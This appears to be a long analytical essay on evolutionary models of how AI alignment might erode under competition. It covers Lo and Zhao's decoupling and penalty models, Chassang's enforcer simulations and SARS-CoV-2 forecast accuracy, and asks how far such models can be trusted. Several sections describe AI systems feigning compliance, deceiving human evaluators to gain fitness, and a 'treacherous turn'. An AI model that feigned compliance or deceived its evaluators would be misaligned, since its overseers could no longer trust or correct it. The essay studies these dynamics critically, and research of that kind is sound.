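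People also have to copy more successful types more often. Under some of the imitation rules that Mertikopoulos and Viossat studied, a type with a small enough handicap keeps a share near one half indefinitely.

Under all these conditions, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic. If offspring match their parents, the transmission term in the Price equation is zero, and a trait associated with lower fitness must decline. Orzack and Sober's objection applies here, since the models give the same result largely because they share the assumption that success determines copying. Their agreement is not evidence that serving human values persistently lowers fitness in any real market.

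### Alignment after human control ends

In Proposition 8, Lo and Zhao prove a more specific result about alignment that people have established by restricting which systems may replicate. They call the end of these restrictions decoupling. After decoupling, a type's growth depends only on its costs, on shocks, and on a fixed human policy for directing help and rewards.

If the type with the highest long-run growth rate is present, the population's average rate of aligned action converges to that type's rate, whatever mix of types human control left behind. If selection favours zero alignment, the least aligned type present takes over. For example, a population whose types take the aligned action 60, 80 and 100 percent of the time would end up at 60 percent, unless mutation or a new developer introduced a less aligned type.

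The decline can be fast. If humans give no rewards and help both kinds of instance equally, the odds of a fully aligned type with an alignment cost of 5 percent against a fully self-directed one fall to 7.7 percent of their initial value after 50 normal generations. In the running example, this reduces the aligned type's share from 90 to 41 percent.

Humans could start to favour alignment later, but aligned systems would have to recover from whatever share they had left. After a 200-generation delay, a share that started at 90 percent would have fallen to 0.03 percent. Even with a 5 percent advantage from then on, aligned systems would need about 210 generations to get back to 90 percent, assuming they had not died out.

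Chassang's simulations with language models fit this result, although they work quite differently. Altruists, simple enforcers and norm enforcers kept alignment up for different lengths of time, but it ended at about the same low level with all three.

Proposition 8's conclusion that the starting mix of types makes no difference in the long run does not hold in every model. It holds in Lo and Zhao's model because the types do not affect one another's growth rates. In Chassang's large-population model with two types, the starting mix determines the outcome, because norm enforcers and selfish farms can each repel a small enough invasion by the other. Alignment still lasts only if later selection favours it, but the mix that humans leave behind can determine what selection favours.

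Developers can keep AI systems aligned despite selection pressure by retraining them, but they would have to continue retraining them, so human control would not really have ended.

The proposition is about real alignment. If a harsh penalty has instead favoured systems that feign compliance, lifting it may reveal widespread self-directed behaviour even though no system has changed. Lo and Zhao compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, except that here nobody needs to have planned it.

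### Deception that raises fitness

Harris derives conditions under which selection favours deception itself. He describes each program by its capability and its strategy for deceiving human evaluators, and assumes that fitness is the sum of their contributions. He assumes that each of these traits in a successor depends only on the same trait in its parent. He also assumes bounded fitness and η-locking, so mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value.

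Since capability and deception vary independently, a single program can have the maximum contribution from both. The highest reachable fitness is therefore the sum of the two maximums, and mean fitness can approach that sum only if both average contributions approach their maximums. For example, if capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, then once mean fitness reaches 1.99, deception must be contributing at least 0.49 on average.

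Real designs may not combine capability and deception so freely. Suppose one design gets 1.5 units of fitness from capability and 0.1 from deception, while another gets 1.2 and 0.5. Selection favours the less capable second design, by 1.7 to 1.6. If evaluators improved enough to halve what deception contributes, selection would favour the first design, by 1.55 to 1.45. So selection does not always maximise both traits, but it favours deception that adds more fitness than is lost through lower capability. If evaluators catch deception often enough for it to lower fitness, as Boudry expects, selection works against it.

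Two other models support this conclusion with different mathematics. Lo and Zhao's feigning type wins under harsh penalties, and Eicher's deceptive beliefs spread when test scores track true value poorly. In all three models, a fallible evaluation determines which systems reproduce. This assumption is easier to defend than a permanent 5 percent disadvantage, because developers and customers can only choose based on what they observe.

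Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance, such as results on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Systems would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though they could still gain by exploiting flaws in the task. His suggestion would do little to protect values that no automatic test can measure.

Whether humans benefit from the fittest programs is a separate question. In the model, a program's benefit to humans is partly random, with an average that depends on the program's fitness. If this average is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, the population's expected benefit converges to the average for programs of maximum fitness. That value could be high or low, so humans could gain or lose as selection raises fitness.

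The limit on harm matters because rare programs could do enormous damage. Suppose one program in 10,000 has low fitness and does 20,000 units of harm, while every other program does 1 unit of good. The average is then about −1, even though nearly all programs are beneficial. As the share of low-fitness programs shrinks towards zero, their effect on the average disappears if harm has a fixed limit, but may not if it has none.

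### Why erosion is not inevitable

In Lo and Zhao's insurance model, competition need not eliminate alignment that puts AI systems at a disadvantage, because human help after shared failures can make up for the disadvantage.

Well-targeted rewards in normal times can have the same effect. Lo and Zhao's condition for full alignment is that r·B is at least c, where B is the reward, c is the cost, and r is 2q − 1 for a targeting accuracy of q. They compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. If the cost is 10 percent and the accuracy is 0.8, r is 0.6, so the reward must be worth at least about 17 percent of a normal generation's offspring.

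Without rewards, alignment becomes harder to sustain as shocks become rarer. If shocks occur in 2 percent of generations instead of 5 percent, and the penalty for alignment stays at 10 percent, even perfect targeting fails once a lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about 20 percent of what humans provide, down from 53 percent. A lineage that cannot restore itself loses all alignment if targeting accuracy is 0.855 or lower.

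AI lineages may also find a more efficient way than alignment to insure against shocks. In another version of the model, a lineage can invest in restoring itself. With a shock probability of 5 percent, a targeting accuracy of 0.95 and full alignment taking 10 percent of output, each unit of resources put into alignment yields nine units of extra human restoration after a shock. If self-restoration yields less than that per unit, selection favours an aligned share of about 45 percent and no investment in self-restoration. If it yields more, the aligned share drops straight to zero. The lineage gives up about 4.5 percent of its normal output both just above and just below this threshold, but humans benefit only below it.

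Chassang's pragmatic enforcers are a second counterexample, and they do not depend on human help. With ordinary norm enforcers and very rare, equally likely mutations in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers among N farms is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)],

where s is now the fraction of beer they give to humans. If they give only 10 percent, their long-run share is 28 percent with 10 farms but 0.6 percent with 50.

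Pragmatic enforcers stop sharing when they are too rare, so they are never less fit than selfish farms. If they give half their beer when they are dominant, they must hold at least two thirds of the population before they start giving any. Their long-run share then stays at one half or more, however many farms there are. Alignment still declined in the simulation, so this counterexample is stronger in theory than in practice. It also works only if farms can see one another's constitutions and need trading partners. Chassang acknowledges that enforcement fails if production becomes heavily concentrated, since nobody can punish a producer that does not need to trade.

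### What group boundaries can protect

How a population is divided can also change which behaviour wins. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people's use of generative AI. Its types are ways of using AI, not competing AI systems, but the model involves a similar conflict between individual success and a shared benefit. A person can use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work, or as a substitute, letting AI produce most of the result.

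In each generation, everyone tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Learners fall short by an average error α, and their results vary by β. AI reduces both, and reduces them more when people use it as a substitute. If n people learn from the same person, the average learner's skill relative to that person is about 0.58β − α, and the best learner's is about β(0.58 + ln n) − α.

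Take 1,000 people, with α = 5 and β = 1 without AI, as an illustration. In one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations, complement use cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, and substitute use cuts both by half. If everyone uses AI the same way, the skills relative to the previous generation's best are:

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
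| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute users do better on average, so others imitate them. But a population of complement users advances faster, because its best learners improve more on the previous best. When everyone could learn from everyone else, only substitute use survived.

Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups, one starting with no AI use, one with 10 percent complement users and one with 10 percent substitute users. In a simulation where 85 percent of contacts were within a person's own group, complement use gradually spread to all three. In further runs with other parameter values, it spread to all three only when the within-group share was above about 90 percent. The model builds on one by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have often cited but seldom tested directly. These simulations show that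 population structure can reverse an outcome, but not how strong real boundaries would need to be.

When a trait puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group, group selection can preserve it only if groups with the trait do better than groups without it. Complement use meets this condition because it speeds up the whole group's learning. Sharing with humans does not meet it in Chassang's economy, where an aligned group grows more slowly than a selfish one because beer given to humans cannot be used for expansion. Dividing AI systems into separate groups would probably protect alignment only if humans gave more help to the groups that served them.

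### Uneven and incomplete declines

The running example no longer produces a smooth curve when shocks hit whole lineages. Lo and Zhao simulated six types, with a shock probability of 5 percent, a cost of 10 percent, perfect targeting and no self-restoration. The more aligned types gained when several shocks came in quick succession, and the less aligned types gained during quiet periods.

In this setting, selection favours an aligned share of one half, so a population of fully aligned systems will eventually lose ground to half-aligned ones. The half-aligned type gains about 5.6 percent on the fully aligned type in each normal generation, but a single shock halves its relative size. Over k generations, the trend adds about 0.017k to the logarithm of the ratio of half-aligned to fully aligned systems, while chance produces a standard deviation of about 0.16√k. For roughly the first 95 generations,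 the typical effect of chance is larger than the trend. An observer could therefore see alignment increase for decades even though selection favours the half-aligned type.

A decline can also accelerate suddenly. In Chassang's simulations, norm enforcers kept alignment higher for longer than simpler enforcers did, but their alignment fell more steeply once selfish farms became established.

Erosion also does not have to end at zero. Selection can maintain a partly aligned population in Lo and Zhao's model, and many of Chassang's late constitutions still had some rule about sharing. But the alignment that remains may be too little. Suppose humans need at least a third of AI activity to be aligned, with the same shock probability and cost as before and no self-restoration. Selection then preserves some alignment whenever targeting accuracy is above about 0.74, but it preserves the required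 third only above about 0.87.

Different parts of alignment may also erode at different speeds. Chassang found that farms were still rejecting many trades at the end of the simulation, when most of the sharing those rejections were meant to protect had gone. Norm enforcers gave humans 27 percent of the beer, compared with 22 percent for simpler enforcers that only rejected partners who did not share. But more of the norm enforcers' trades failed, so humans received almost the same amount, about 3,470 units compared with 3,410. A model that tracked only the percentage of beer going to humans would have overstated what they gained from stricter enforcement.

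### Why the date remains uncertain

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. Even if someone knew all the parameters, chance would leave the date uncertain. If the half-aligned type starts out one hundredth as common as the fully aligned one, it takes about 280 generations on average to catch up, with a standard deviation of about 160. If a generation lasts three months to a year, the average is 70 to 280 years, with a standard deviation of 40 to 160 years.

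The model is more useful for checking whether a proposed date is plausible. Lo and Zhao prove that, even with random shocks, the average time to overtake is at least the value given by the earlier formula, the logarithm of the leader's initial lead divided by the newcomer's advantage in log growth. For a type that starts out one hundredth as common as the leader to overtake it in an average of ten generations, its advantage would have to be at least 0.46, more than 25 times the advantage in this example.

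## Whether such models clarify or mislead

Biologists have checked forecasts from models closely related to the running example against what later happened. The best records come from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because laboratories around the world sequenced millions of samples and recorded when each was collected.

### Forecasts of virus variants

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested several models on data from eight countries in 2022. The simplest is the replicator equation with constant fitness. It gives the share of variant v on day t as

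exp(αᵥ + δᵥt) / Σ exp(αᵤ + δᵤt),

where αᵥ sets the variant's starting level, δᵥ is its growth rate, and the sum runs over all variants. Twice a month, the models received only the sequences that laboratories had submitted by that date. Abousamra and colleagues then compared the estimates with shares calculated later from fuller data. As a benchmark, they used a naive forecast in which the latest observed shares simply stay the same.

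The errors of the constant-fitness model, in percentage points, were:

| Country | Mean, 30 days back | Mean, same day | Mean, 30 days ahead | Median, 30 days ahead | Naive mean, 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 13.9 |
| United States | 0.4 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Japan | 1.4 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| South Africa | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 21.4 |
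| Vietnam | 4.0 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 33.2 |

Assuming constant fitness cut the average 30-day error by more than half in all five countries. Most forecasts were very accurate, but a minority had errors large enough to raise the average far above the median. The forecast ranges were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequencing, the 95 percent ranges contained the later result less than half the time.

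New variants were the hardest to forecast. The estimated advantage of a new variant often changed sharply during its first one to three weeks, when few sequences were available. The models also cannot foresee future mutations, which Abousamra and colleagues say limits how far ahead their forecasts can be useful.

In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) compared models from different research groups, scoring estimates for dates from 31 days before submission to 10 days after it. Their baseline assumed constant growth rates, used the last 50 days of national data, and gave every state the same forecast. Outside California, the baseline scored best on the main measure of accuracy, and the next best model scored 0.3 percent worse. Two models built for California did 1 to 2 percent better than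 the baseline there, probably because they had faster and more plentiful local data.

The most recent data could be badly misleading. In February 2025, a variant called 25A seemed to jump from under 25 percent to 50 percent of US samples outside California in one week, but fuller data later showed a much more gradual rise. Models tended to do worse early in 25A's spread than later. MacArthur and colleagues did not ask for forecasts of variants that had yet to appear, because new variants emerge so randomly. They caution that the baseline has performed worse since the test period.

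### Influenza and advantages that expire

The same approach works much less well for H3N2, a seasonal influenza virus. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues followed 120 mutations that had risen from zero to about 30 percent of the population. If these mutations had a lasting advantage, most should have kept rising. Instead, their average share stopped rising, and after two months their shares were spread about evenly above and below 30 percent. A mutation's probability of eventually taking over was roughly equal to its current share, as it would be if chance alone decided.

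Barrat-Charlaix and Neher (2024), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity*, explain this with fitness that expires. A new variant spreads because it can infect people who are immune to older ones. As it spreads, people become immune to it as well, and its advantage disappears. If x is the variant's share and s its growth advantage, their simplest version is

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) and ds/dt = −ν·x·s,

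where ν determines how quickly the advantage wears off. Dividing the second equation by the first gives ds/dx = −ν/(1 − x). A variant that starts out rare with an advantage s₀ therefore stops growing at a share of 1 − e^(−s₀/ν). That is 95 percent if ν is a third of s₀, 63 percent if they are equal, and 28 percent if ν is three times s₀. With a constant advantage, the variant would take over completely.

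In the same analysis, SARS-CoV-2 mutations that reached a given share kept rising, at least until newer variants displaced them. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher expect a variant to take over when it spreads faster than immunity changes, or when it is simply better at infecting people. Data on immunity can help too. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* describes a model that calculates each variant's fitness from how many people it could infect, given past infections, protection across variants, and waning immunity. The model closely reproduced when several variants replaced one another in 2022 and 2023.

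An unconstrained AI system's advantage could be temporary or lasting. If it wins customers by exploiting people who have not yet learned to check its work, its advantage may disappear as they learn. If it is cheaper to run because it skips safety checks, its advantage might not shrink at all as customers gain experience.

### Wild animals that did not change as predicted

Biologists often forecast evolution in animals with the breeder's equation, R = h²·S. S is how far the parents' average differs from the population average, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the expected change in the next generation's average. If the parents are on average 2 centimetres taller than the population and heritability is one third, their offspring should be about 0.7 centimetres taller than the previous generation's average.

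The equation works well on farms, where breeders choose the parents, but has often failed in the wild. *Explaining Stasis* (Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk, 2001) reviews such cases. In a well-known study of red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, Kruuk and colleagues reported in 2002 that males with larger antlers had more offspring and that antler size was heritable. Yet average antler size had not increased over nearly 30 years. A likely explanation is that eating well helps males grow large antlers and win fights, but their offspring do not inherit their diet.

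In 2012, Morrissey and colleagues found a similar problem in Soay sheep on St Kilda. The breeder's equation predicted that the sheep would get larger, but they were not getting larger. A method that measures how fitness varies with the inherited part of size, instead of with size itself, did not predict an increase.

Forecasts about AI systems could make the same error. A system's behaviour depends partly on its model weights, which later systems may inherit, and partly on settings that the deploying company chooses. Suppose rich companies tend to switch safeguards off and also have the largest sales forces. Unconstrained systems would then outsell constrained ones, but later systems built on the same weights would inherit neither the settings nor the sales force. In the running example, selection lowers the constrained share by 0.47 percentage points in the first generation. With a heritability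 of one third, the breeder's equation would predict a fall of 0.16 points, but the real fall could be zero.

### What AI forecasters lack

Virus forecasters can usually agree on what they are counting because a public reference tree assigns each sequence to a variant. When researchers revise the tree, MacArthur and colleagues still score old forecasts with the version in use at the time. AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a system serves human values. If they changed their test halfway through a forecast, the measured share of aligned systems could change even if no system had. Like the virus forecasters, they could keep using the original test, including on new systems.

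People who forecast value erosion among AI systems also lack repeated results to check their forecasts against. Abousamra and colleagues could score forecasts from 24 dates in each of eight countries and compare how the same variants spread in different places. The market for AI systems is largely global, so there are few separate populations to compare, and no one has a comparable series of past forecasts of value erosion to score.

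Even the successful SARS-CoV-2 forecasts covered only a short period in evolutionary terms. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher put a generation of respiratory viruses at roughly a week, so the 30-day forecasts that Abousamra and colleagues tested covered about four generations. In the running example, the constrained type takes 43 generations to fall to half, so forecasting that event means predicting about ten times as many generations ahead.

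### What toy models can teach

A model can be useful even if it cannot predict when something will happen. The economist Robert Sugden defended such models in *Credible Worlds* (2000), with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as one of his examples. Schelling showed that households can end up in sharply divided neighbourhoods even if each would be content in a mixed one. No real city works like his grid of squares, but Sugden argues that the model describes a world that could exist, and that we may cautiously infer something about our own world if the two seem similar enough.

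Toy models can also expose an unnoticed premise, such as the assumption that more reliable AI is easier for humans to control. In Lo and Zhao's model, greater reliability can make control harder. People can keep skills that work without AI, which reduces their reproduction in normal times by a fraction c_H, or depend on AI and leave no offspring when it fails. If AI fails with probability p_H per human generation, selection favours keeping independent skills p_H/c_H of the time, up to a maximum of 1. Controlling AI requires people who can manage without it, so the penalty that humans can impose on self-directed systems is proportional to this share and can shrink as AI becomes more reliable.

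Take their values of 0.3 for c_H, 20 percent for the cost of alignment and 50 percent for the largest possible penalty, and assume 50 AI generations per human generation. Evaluators make no mistakes and no system feigns compliance, so a penalty works if it is larger than the cost of alignment:

| Chance of failure per AI generation | Chance per human generation | Independent share | Available penalty | Penalty needed |
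|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% | 50% | over 20% |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 32% | 16% | over 20% |

In the model, making failures five times rarer causes humans to lose control, because too few people keep the skills that control requires. The model treats these skills as an inherited human trait, which is hardly realistic, and an institution could require its staff to practise them. But the model does suggest that it is worth measuring how many organisations could still evaluate and restrict AI systems if they had to work without AI.

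*Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), by the philosophers Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, distinguishes toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A toy model of the solar system is based on Newtonian mechanics and can help explain how planets actually move. A model without that support, such as Schelling's, usually shows only how something could happen.

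Population genetics has a long record of success, but much of that success depends on knowing how genes pass from parent to offspring. Retraining an AI model works quite differently, so evolutionary models of AI are less well confirmed than their resemblance to population genetics suggests. Mostly the arithmetic of growth rates carries over, which researchers can use to explain how human values could erode but not to forecast how they will.

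### Doubts about learning from models

In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues that studying a highly simplified model teaches us nothing about a real system unless we have grounds to think the model resembles it in the relevant way. Defenders often reply that such models can at least refute claims that something is impossible or inevitable.

Lo and Zhao's insurance model refutes the claim that competition alone makes erosion inevitable, but it cannot show that alignment will survive in the real world. Fumagalli's objection is therefore strong against taking comfort from this model, or alarm from a pessimistic one, but weak against using models to check whether an argument is valid.

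In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith warn that modellers easily come to treat statements about a model as statements about the world. They distinguish tasks like weather forecasting, where forecasters can check many predictions against results, from tasks like projecting the climate decades ahead, where conditions are new and the results come too late to correct the model. For the second kind of task, running the model more often or adding decimal places doesn't make it more trustworthy. Experts have to judge how the model might be wrong and how likely that is.

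Thirty-day virus forecasts, like weather forecasts, can soon be checked against what happened. Forecasts of value erosion are more like climate projections, but they have no equivalent of well-tested physics. Researchers could make some AI forecasts easier to check by publishing monthly predictions of the share of AI use that particular systems will have three months later, and scoring them against a forecast of no change. A bad record would be a strong reason to distrust a forecast for 2060, though a good record would not validate it.

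### Abstracts and limitations

Authors often know the limits of their models perfectly well, but readers may not get as far as the page that explains them. Three works show how a prominent statement can differ from what the rest of the text allows:

| Work | Title or abstract | Qualification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Abousamra and colleagues | Fitness models give accurate short-term forecasts | Uncertainty ranges were far too narrow where data were best |
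| Willis and colleagues | In larger groups, populations converge to states where Selfish agents dominate | The analysis finds where selection pushes, not when a real population would get there |
| Lo and Zhao | Alignment established through control may erode once restrictions end | Key parameters are hard to estimate, and the thresholds are theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts |

None of these abstracts is dishonest. Abousamra and colleagues report both the small median error and the much larger mean error in their abstract. Willis and colleagues correctly use "converges" in theirs to describe the simulation, but a hurried reader could easily take the word as a prediction about real AI assistants.

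Lo and Zhao's model shows only that human values would erode among AI systems under certain conditions. Their abstract uses "can" and "may" throughout, which seems cautious, but "may erode" sounds like a judgement that erosion is reasonably likely. Their conclusion that humans should build institutions to evaluate AI while they still have influence over it is sensible. How urgent this is depends on how likely those conditions are, which cannot be estimated from the model.

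Popular accounts can leave out the conditions that a model's conclusions depend on. A short LessWrong post by bturtel describes natural selection as a force that shapes AI "independently of our best intentions" and then lists Lewontin's three conditions for it. But those three conditions also hold when people deliberately choose which systems to copy. The quoted phrase is more defensible if it means that many separate choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted.

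### What "selfish" explains

The vocabulary of these models can also mislead. Boudry argues that calling AI systems "selfish" is redundant and misleading while humans are breeding them. It is simpler to say that people breed poodles because they like fluffy dogs than to say that poodle genes manipulate this fondness in order to spread. Calling an AI system "selfish" similarly attributes a human breeder's purpose to the machine.

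Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. The example is weak evidence that selectors lack control, because the breeders got what they wanted. A stronger argument is that selection sometimes favours a trait the selectors are trying to remove. In Lo and Zhao's penalty model, regulators want genuine compliance, but a harsh penalty makes feigned compliance spread. One could predict this result by asking which systems leave the most copies, but not from the regulators' aims alone.

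Boudry's criticism therefore applies when the selectors' goals already explain which systems spread, but not when the systems that spread defeat those goals. Even then, "selfish" is a poor word for general readers, who will naturally think of motives, and "favoured by selection" makes the same point without implying any.

Boudry says that evidence of Darwinian deception would have to show that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that deceptiveness is heritable and increases fitness in the environment where selection happens. This standard is demanding but fair, and researchers could test each part separately.

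### Questions to ask about a forecast

Readers can check most forecasts of this kind without redoing the mathematics. For example, Lo and Zhao write in the body of their paper that alignment installed through human control "can therefore erode rapidly" after that control ends. This is the example from the previous section with a 5 percent cost and untargeted human help, where 50 AI generations pass in one human generation.

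1. **What exactly is falling?** It is the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems, which drops by about 92 percent. That sounds like near-extinction, but the effect on the aligned share depends on where it starts. A share of 99 percent falls only to 88 percent, while a share of 50 percent falls to 7.

2. **How long does it take in years?** One human generation is 25 to 30 years, so "rapidly" here means within a few decades. If AI generations last a year, a 90 percent share falls only to 71 percent in 25 years. If they last three months, it falls to 5 percent.

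3. **Which assumption produces the result?** Here it is that humans give aligned systems no special advantage. Well-targeted rewards could cancel the 5 percent disadvantage completely.

4. **Which competitors have to exist?** The example needs a fully self-directed type. Suppose the least aligned type available still took the aligned action 80 percent of the time and started with 10 percent of the population. Average alignment would then fall only from 98 to 97 percent in 50 generations. The reader should therefore ask how likely a developer is to release a less aligned system.

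5. **Do the authors get a different answer elsewhere?** The much slower adjustment that Lo and Zhao simulate in an appendix typically takes 12 to 45 human generations. The two results rest on different assumptions and do not contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a misleading idea of the speed.

6. **What observation would count against it?** Lo and Zhao do not test the claim on a real AI population. A partial test might use models whose weights anyone can download, since their developers no longer control who copies them. Researchers could track how often people use the original version of a model and a version without its safeguards. If the example's numbers applied, the ratio of original to modified copies in use would fall by about 5 percent every six months. If it stayed level for several years, at least one of the example's assumptions would be wrong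 for that market.
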